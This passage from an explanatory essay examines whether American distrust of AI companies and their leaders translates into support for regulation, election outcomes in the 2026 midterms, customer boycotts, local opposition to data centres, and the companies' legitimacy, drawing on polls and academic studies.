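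Distrust and perceived risk go together, and the reason they do determines which figures better describe the effect of distrust. If people distrust the companies first and therefore see AI as dangerous, part of the effect of distrust passes through perceived risk, and the larger figures are more accurate. If people fear AI first and come to distrust whoever builds it, the smaller figures are more accurate. Bullock and colleagues lean towards the view that trust in companies matters mainly through its effect on perceived risk, but they acknowledge that a survey conducted at a single time can't establish causes.

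The study covers only slowdowns and bans, which are more drastic than most proposed laws. Someone who distrusts Sam Altman might not want to slow AI but might want outside inspectors in his company's labs. Distrust could be more closely linked to support for oversight like this.

Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018 and found that trust in companies, governments or international bodies did not predict support for developing AI. By contrast, earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trusted the institutions involved were more supportive. The 2018 result doesn't directly contradict the later study, because a person can support developing AI and also want it to go more slowly. Most people in 2018 had also never used a chatbot like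 ChatGPT, so they may not have connected AI with any particular company.

### Rules from a government that people also distrust

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how much confidence people had in various institutions to manage AI in the public's best interests. Some 41 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies, compared with 26 per cent for the federal government. No institution had the confidence of a majority. People had less confidence in each large company named in the survey than in "tech companies" as a category. Yet 82 per cent of Americans in the same survey agreed that AI or robots need careful management.

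The government still had the lower rating in Pew's February 2026 survey, and only about a third of Americans had confidence in elected officials that November. In May 2026, two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in a CBS News poll thought government policy probably or certainly wouldn't ensure appropriate use of AI. Large majorities also thought AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain power and replace workers.

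Zhang and Dafoe describe two studies that differ on whether people want regulation from a government they distrust. Philippe Aghion and other economists found in 2010 that people who distrust others tend to want more regulation even where they think the government is corrupt. Such people may think a bad regulator is better than none. Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba used more extensive data in 2015 and found that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than major companies.

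Polls show strong demand for AI rules in the United States, whereas Pitlik and Kouba's finding would suggest weak demand, because the government rates below the companies there. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, found that 80 per cent of adults, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. They also found that 97 per cent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules of some kind. These figures come from *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a collection of polls compiled by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter regulation.

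The 80 per cent figure is more informative than the 97 per cent figure because its question included a trade-off. Someone who favours "rules" in general might want every new model licensed, or only a ban on fraud.

People agree less about who should make or enforce the rules. Every row of the table except the last comes from Public Citizen's collection.

| Possible overseer | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
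| Technology executives | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | 82% of voters don't trust them to regulate themselves |
| A federal agency | Same poll | 56% would support one |
| A government board that approves advanced models before release | AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 73% support it, along with required safety measures |
| State and local leaders | Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, May 2025 | 53% trust them more than Congress on AI rules |
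| Independent experts | Gallup, 2025 | 72% want them to test AI for safety |
| The president | Fox News, December 2025 | About 10% want him to regulate AI |
| An independent scientific or ethics board | Morning Consult, February 2026 | 22% trust it most to make decisions about AI, the top answer |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other, because some polls let people approve of several overseers and others made them choose one. The AI Policy Institute and Common Sense Media, which commissioned their polls, favour stricter rules. Gallup asked about testing, a weaker form of oversight than most of the other polls asked about, because an expert can test a model without having the power to stop its release.

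The 2023 poll comes closest to showing how many people who distrust the leaders also support a regulator. In that poll, 82 per cent of voters distrusted the executives to regulate themselves and 56 per cent supported a federal agency, so at least 26 per cent distrusted the executives without supporting the agency. Some of them may have been undecided, and others may have preferred a different overseer.

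Trust in government seems to make people who want restraint more likely to support restrictions on AI. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted governments more were more supportive of slowing AI than people who trusted governments less but had the same trust in AI and the companies. Part of the effect comes from how they measured trust, since two of the three questions were about governments' power to regulate. When they used only the question about trust itself, the effect on support for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09.

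Without adjustment, the relationship reverses, and people who trusted governments were less keen to slow AI (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to trust the companies and the technology, and so felt less need for restraint. Restoring trust in government might therefore do little to advance AI regulation if it also restored trust in business.

### Why a large majority may change little

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, as distinct from their opinion on it. A small group that cares intensely about an issue can have more influence than a large majority that doesn't.

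Suppose that 80 of every 100 voters want a strict AI law and 20 oppose it. Only 2 per cent of the supporters would switch their vote over the issue, but 15 per cent of the opponents would, perhaps because they work for AI companies or hope to have a data centre's taxes pay for their schools. A senator who votes for the law can expect to gain and lose:

Gain: 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 votes

Loss: 20 × 0.15 = 3 votes

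A politician can lose votes by doing what four-fifths of her voters want. She can lose more if opponents of the policy also pay for advertisements against her.

AI ranked low among voters' priorities before the elections of November 2026. In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of it (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest in Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). In the AP Voter Poll of people who voted, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That left only about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

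AI looks more important when voters can name several concerns than when they can name only one. In the exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, a major factor. Both results can be accurate, because a voter may care about data centres and still care more about his grocery bill. People also readily call something a factor when a pollster mentions it.

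Those voters' choices are better evidence of how much the issue mattered to them. According to the CBS News exit polls, most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. They may have sincerely opposed data centres, but few of them changed party over the issue.

### The 2026 midterm elections

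AI companies' investors and leaders spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The industry was split. A network called Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that a rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports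 Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

The table shows where some of the money went, using Sataua's figures.

| Contest | Spending by AI super PACs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
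| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint, Republican | Flint conceded |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer, Republican | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican | Ricketts won |

Bores was the most prominent target. As a member of the New York State Assembly, he co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for opponents of regulation. Public First had also outspent its rival by almost two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores thought the spending drew more attention to AI as a political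 issue.

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews made the industry's support a campaign issue by calling her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Graham received more than three times as much from groups promoting AI as any other candidate in the country (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Graham's defeat fits the idea that technology money now hurts candidates. But allies also send money to candidates in serious trouble, so she might have lost by a similar margin without it.

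Accounts differ on how much AI affected the overall midterm result. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress. Other accounts emphasise Donald Trump and the economy. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (PBS News, 2026) reports that most voters were exasperated with Trump, and exit polls from CBS News (2026) indicated that economic issues hurt his party.

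The results in the table fit the national swing against Republicans better than a revolt against the AI industry. Three of the four Republicans listed lost, two of them backed by Leading the Future and one by Public First. The fourth, Ricketts, won with Public First's support. The Democrat backed by Leading the Future also won. Stan, citing Fortune's count, reports that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

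The swing also makes the industry's spending look less effective than it may have been. According to Rouhandeh, groups promoting AI had spent about $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. A committee that spends most of its money on one party's candidates in a bad year for that party will back many losing candidates, whatever voters think of AI. To find out whether the spending hurt candidates, researchers would have to compare Republicans the groups supported with similar Republicans they didn't.

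Win rates are a poor guide too, because political committees can raise theirs by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Molly White makes this point in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), which reports that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats, according to Stan.

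That caution came after a change of tactics, which Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes to a backlash from both parties. His analysis for The Intercept found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million at the end of the campaign, so it hadn't run out of money. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

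The spending can still be useful to its donors when it fails to win elections. Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that AI super PACs also aim to punish lawmakers who promote state AI rules. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to regulate AI, whatever her voters want. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress comes from this kind of fear, and that the industry's losses in November have weakened it.

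Musk and other billionaires also fared badly. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. But voters evidently found it easier to oppose a billionaire's candidate than to agree on what to do about billionaires. A proposed wealth tax in California was trailing the day after the election, although the state leans heavily towards the Democrats. If voters had mainly wanted to punish the very rich, the tax should have done well there.

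### Whether public opinion shapes law

Political scientists disagree about how much ordinary citizens' opinions affect American law. The best-known argument that the effect is small is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated the opinions of middle-income Americans and of those at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it.

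Gilens and Page found that the opinion of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on its own, but had almost no separate influence once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. A proposal that one in five affluent people supported had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption, compared with about 45 per cent for one that four in five supported. Even changes that 80 per cent of the public favoured happened only about 43 per cent of the time.

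One objection is that the two income groups rarely disagree. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those, and the middle-income group on 47 per cent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical model also tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens, because the two groups' opinions are too similar for it to separate reliably.

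Gilens and Page answered that citizens have no real power if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. Their critics showed that middle-income citizens often get the policies they want, but not that these citizens' opinions caused those policies. Still, this finding weakens any claim that the affluent simply overrule everyone else.

Evidence from the American states gives stronger support to the idea that public opinion influences policy. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 study by Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw, who tracked opinion and policy in the states from 1936 to 2014. When a state's residents became more liberal or more conservative, its policies later moved in the same direction. The changes were gradual, and much of the response came from politicians already in office rather than from new ones. Zhang and Dafoe expect public opinion to gain influence over AI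 policy too.

AI regulation differs from the conflicts between the rich and the middle class that Gilens and Page had in mind. In the study by Bullock and colleagues, income made little difference to support for slowing or banning AI, and in the Rutgers survey most Democrats and most Republicans wanted strict regulation. If affluent people also want rules, their influence should help to pass them. However, Gilens and Page's affluent group consisted of well-off professionals, whose opinions are not evidence of what Musk or Andreessen thinks. The major AI companies and their investors are also divided, as the two super PAC networks show, so organised interests don't all want the same policy.

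Lawmakers have cited distrust of the companies when arguing for particular laws. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to stop companies offering AI companions to children. Blumenthal argued that large technology companies could no longer be trusted to do the right thing on their own because they kept putting profit ahead of children's safety. His statement shows that a sponsor found distrust a useful argument, but not that voters' distrust led him to write the bill. He was also describing the companies' conduct, which he could judge without knowing public opinion.

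California is an example of slow and partial change. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful models take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a milder law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The public has a better chance of getting its way when it wants to prevent a change, because Congress only has to do nothing. In the May 2025 Echelon Insights poll for Common Sense Media, nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a moratorium from Trump's budget bill. State officials from both parties had also fought it, so we can't tell how much public opinion affected the vote. The following month, Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and the aim of overriding state AI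 laws.

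## Does the distrust cost the companies their legitimacy?

Distrust has so far done little harm to AI companies' standing with customers and investors. They have lost more support in the places where they want to build data centres, although residents there complain mainly about the buildings and about AI, and seldom about the companies' leaders.

An organisation has legitimacy when people generally accept that its power and conduct are proper. Legitimacy differs from trust, because people can accept someone's right to decide without wanting to rely on that person. For example, a football fan may think a referee is incompetent and still accept the penalty the referee awards.

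Suchman (1995) distinguished three kinds of legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy*. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy with people who accept it because it serves their interests, moral legitimacy with people who think what it does is right, and cognitive legitimacy with people who find it so familiar that they take it for granted. Reinecke, Bommel and Spicer point out that pragmatic legitimacy involves calculation, while cognitive legitimacy works through assumptions that people hardly know they hold.

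A translator, for example, may use ChatGPT every day because it halves her working time, which gives OpenAI pragmatic legitimacy with her. She may also think OpenAI was wrong to train it on other translators' work without paying them, in which case the company lacks moral legitimacy with her. Google has cognitive legitimacy with her if she has never wondered whether one company should run her search engine, maps and email. Figures on how often she uses ChatGPT would reflect only OpenAI's pragmatic legitimacy.

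A company can have hundreds of millions of users and still face widespread distrust. Poll questions about confidence come closest to measuring moral legitimacy, while usage figures mostly measure pragmatic legitimacy. Moral disapproval hurts a company when the people who disapprove can withhold something it needs, such as money, land or labour.

### Customers

Most Americans now use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July 2026. In the month before the survey, 59 per cent had used AI at least a few times and 21 per cent had never used it. In the Quinnipiac poll cited earlier, use was growing while trust stayed low.

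Heavy users of AI tend to have a better opinion of it than non-users, but they are almost as likely to oppose a new data centre in their area. In the Annenberg survey, 54 per cent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Sixty per cent of heavy users opposed a local data centre, compared with 64 per cent of non-users.

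The best evidence that customers will punish a company for its leader comes from Tesla. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) estimated how many American sales the company lost because of Elon Musk's politics. They used monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid vehicles in each county from March 2020 to April 2025, and measured each county's politics by its votes in the last two presidential elections. They expected any effect to start after October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter.

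Comparing Democratic and Republican counties before and after that date would give a reliable estimate only if Tesla sales in the two had previously moved in parallel. Sales in Democratic counties had been pulling ahead, so Gillingham and his co-authors used two other methods.

One method assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line. For every 10,000 vehicles on the road, monthly Tesla sales in an imaginary all-Democratic county had been gaining 0.147 cars a month on those in an all-Republican county. After October 2022 they lost 0.048 a month instead:

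−0.048 − 0.147 = −0.195

Thirty months later, the all-Democratic county was buying about 6 fewer Teslas a month, relative to the Republican one, than the old trend predicted. The equivalent change for other electric and hybrid vehicles was +0.191, nearly the same size in the opposite direction, which suggests that people who turned against Tesla bought a rival's car.

The other method compares Tesla sales with sales of those rival vehicles in the same county, which removes the effect of any general growth in Democrats' enthusiasm for electric cars. On this measure, Democratic and Republican counties followed parallel trends before October 2022.

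The straight-line method gave a loss of about 1.02 million sales up to April 2025, equal to 67 per cent of the Teslas Americans actually bought in that time. The comparison with rivals gave a loss of 1.26 million, or 83 per cent.

Industry analysts doubted the estimates, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). The estimates imply that without Musk's politics Tesla would have sold roughly a million cars a year in the United States, about 50% more than its 2023 peak of about 671,000. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built that many.

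Both methods may exaggerate the loss because they measure it in cars rather than percentages. Suppose Tesla's ageing models lost a fifth of their buyers everywhere. A county that had been buying 20 Teslas a month would lose 4, and one that had been buying 5 would lose 1. Democratic counties bought more Teslas to begin with, so the study could attribute part of an ordinary decline to Musk's politics. The main estimates also assume that his politics had no effect on Republicans, although Gillingham and colleagues calculate from survey answers that this assumption makes little difference.

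The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In a March 2025 YouGov poll that the study cites, 71 per cent of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't own a Tesla or wouldn't consider one. Among Republican voters, only 3 per cent said he made them favour Tesla, and 7 per cent said he put them off.

Tesla may be a poor guide to AI services. A car is an expensive purchase that the neighbours can see, and Musk antagonised the voters who had been Tesla's best customers. People use chatbots in private, often without paying, and many couldn't say who runs the company. Others use whatever their employer has bought. Drivers who gave up on Tesla could also switch to a carmaker whose chief executive they had never heard of. Someone who left ChatGPT because of Sam Altman would probably switch to Google, Meta, Anthropic or xAI, and young adults trusted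 the leaders of those companies no more than they trusted him.

A boycott could, however, hurt an AI company much faster than it could hurt Tesla, because users can change chatbots in minutes, while drivers replace a car every few years. Estimates of what any boycott has cost an AI service are hard to find. The Tesla study measured a reaction to party politics, which may be stronger than any reaction to how a leader handles AI.

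### Communities

Local governments can refuse permission to build data centres, which gives residents a power they lack over AI itself. The Annenberg survey found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 14 per cent supported them. Opposition was up from 49 per cent in February and March. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found higher opposition in March, at 71 per cent. The wording explains some of the difference, since a quarter of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, while Gallup's had to lean one way unless they volunteered no opinion. Fewer of Gallup's respondents, 53 per cent, opposed a local nuclear power plant.

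Data centres used to attract much less hostility. In an earlier poll described by Harvard's Salata Institute, they scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), while petrochemical plants scored 0.37. In Suchman's terms, the companies may have lost cognitive legitimacy where data centres are concerned, because residents once took the buildings for granted and then came to see them as something they could refuse.

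Local opponents of data centers often succeed in stopping them. Community opposition stopped 16 American projects worth an estimated $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025, according to the climate consultancy Relae (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five.

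Counts that include delays are higher. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports that the same tracker counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. Voters in dozens of cities approved limits or bans in November, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026).

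Amazon is one of the few companies run by a well-known technology leader to appear among the individual cases. In October it gave up a $427 million data centre plan in Virginia after neighbours objected (Ehsan, 2026, *Amazon Just Walked Away From a $427 Million Data Center Plan*). More often the developer is a little-known firm. Energy Storage Solutions abandoned a $19.2 billion campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina. Residents had questioned its effects on water, electricity bills, air quality and daily life, and investors had concerns too (TMC Insight, 2026, *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center*). In East Texas, Diode Ventures cancelled a project after a local backlash and blamed the governor's tougher stance on rural data centres (Huff, 2026, *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash*).

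These defeats have not stopped the wider expansion. Clark and Halsey argued in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (February 2026) that ageing power grids and slow connections threatened the expansion far more than residents' opposition did. Cancellations have continued since, so opposition may now be a larger part of the problem.

### What residents object to

When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources the centres use, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Another 16 per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about the local quality of life, and a similar share about utility bills and other costs. Most of the remaining answers were about AI. Gallup's summary has no category for the companies' leaders.

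But local nuisance can't be the whole explanation. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which only 8 per cent of opponents lived near a data centre. People may fear for their water before anyone builds one, but some results are hard to explain by water or noise. In an August poll for ITIF, most Americans supported building data centres for online banking or video streaming, but support fell when the purpose was training AI models. Even an AI laboratory's office space had less support than data centres for banking, although people generally welcomed offices.

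A randomised experiment at the University of Virginia also suggests that people's views of AI affect their reactions to data centres. Researchers compared reactions to data centres, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, and the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the other three on their merits but use data centres to judge the AI industry as a whole. That finding is about the industry, though, not leaders such as Altman or Musk. The recent rise in opposition doesn't seem to come from changed views of AI, because Annenberg found that expectations of AI's effect on the country barely moved while opposition to local data centres rose 12 points.

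Distrust of the companies shows most clearly in arguments about secrecy. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and some buy land through shell companies, which can get them better terms. Critics argue that these agreements keep elected officials from discussing a project with their constituents (Uptime Institute (2026)). In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, Gutierrez (2026) used nearly 500 documents to study seven disputes and found that the most consistent complaint was about hidden customers and closed-door talks. The study chose the seven for variety, so they may not be typical, and its publisher, the consultancy now called Relae, recommends the early consultation that the study found lacking. The finding is still plausible, because someone who learns that an unnamed company has been negotiating with the council for a year can distrust the project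 without having an opinion of any chief executive.

Money could win over some opponents. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults how large a one-off tax rebate would make them support a local data centre. The median answer among people who didn't already support one was $10,000. About 17 per cent of the sample were supporters, so paying everyone that much would in theory raise support to about three-fifths:

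17 + (83 / 2) ≈ 59 per cent

In a county of median size, the rebates would cost $240 million, a little over 1 per cent of the price of the Edgecombe campus. People who would accept such a deal are withholding pragmatic legitimacy, which a company can buy. Another 22 per cent of non-supporters wanted more than $1 million, and many of them probably object on moral grounds. Real residents might bargain harder, or refuse money that looked like a bribe.

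Some communities are better able to refuse a data centre than others. Gutierrez examined 46 projects that opposition had stopped or stalled and found that the areas around them were slightly whiter and better off than the country as a whole. Almost none were in poorer areas with more pollution. Residents there may welcome the jobs, but they may also lack the time, lawyers and political connections to win, so a data centre that goes ahead unopposed doesn't necessarily have the neighbours' consent.

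### Investors

Public distrust did not keep investors away from Anthropic. When the company went public in November 2026, its valuation made each of its seven co-founders worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News. One of them is Dario Amodei, whom most young adults in CNBC's August poll didn't trust to act responsibly on AI.

Investors need to believe that a company will make money, which they can do while doubting that its leaders care about the public. But Anthropic is a fairly weak test of whether public distrust of a leader lowers what investors will pay, because many Americans don't know who Amodei is, and the company has a good reputation among those who know it. A company with a famous and disliked leader would be a stronger test. Also, no one can observe what investors would have paid for Anthropic's shares if the public had trusted Amodei more.

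Distrust worries investors once it threatens sales. In early 2025, Tesla's shareholders pleaded with Musk to step back from his government work and focus on the company (Fortune, 2025).

### Employees and recruits

Employees have unusual power over frontier AI companies because few people know how to build the most capable models. OpenAI's employees used that power to get Altman reinstated after the board dismissed him in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave unless he returned. Loyalty may not have been their only motive, since many were about to sell shares at a high price and the crisis put that sale at risk.

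Some employees who left later did cite the leadership as a reason. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left that spring, told the news site Vox that he had lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly.

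Both men based their distrust on what they saw while working inside the company, not on the leaders' poor standing with the public. Their distrust is therefore better informed than most survey answers, though each saw only part of the organisation. Leike then joined Anthropic, so in his case distrust of one leader moved a skilled researcher to a competitor and left the industry as a whole no weaker.

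It is hard to find surveys of students or engineers on whether a chief executive's reputation would put them off a job. High pay and interesting work may attract recruits who share the public's doubts, just as convenience attracts users.

### The right to decide for everyone

Suchman's theory describes what people accept but doesn't address what they ought to accept. Some critics think the companies have no right to make decisions that affect everyone. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* quotes a protester in Philadelphia who worried about water and electricity but also objected to "unaccountable tech companies" that expand surveillance.

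The argument is strongest where people can't opt out. A company that releases a model able to do most office work affects clerks who have never used it. They didn't choose the company's leaders and can't remove them. If most of them also doubt those leaders will act in the public's interest, it is hard to claim the clerks have consented in any sense.

One reply is that a company's right to act comes from law and oversight. Passengers don't have to elect Boeing's chief executive or like him, because regulators decide whether its aircraft may fly. A popularity test would also have absurd results. SpaceX would have the right to develop AI in the eyes of most Republicans but not most Democrats, and a charming but reckless leader would have more freedom than a careful but unpopular one.

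This reply is right that legitimacy doesn't depend on liking a chief executive, but it holds only if the oversight exists. In the Annenberg survey, 68 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The industry also spends heavily to influence the rules that are supposed to make its power legitimate.

A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters gives some support to the idea that rules can win acceptance for AI companies even when the companies are unpopular. Opposition to a local data centre was 57 per cent with no AI-specific rules and 38 per cent with safety rules attached, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*. The institute campaigns for such rules and chose the wording, so the size of the drop deserves caution. Still, the rules seem to have made the same data centre more acceptable,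 even though they don't save water or change who runs the company.

Edgecombe County's residents could take their objections to elected commissioners, who were discussing a two-year moratorium when the developer gave up. People who object to a new AI model have no equivalent forum. The laws in California and New York rely mainly on disclosure and don't give the public or its representatives a vote on whether a company should release a model.
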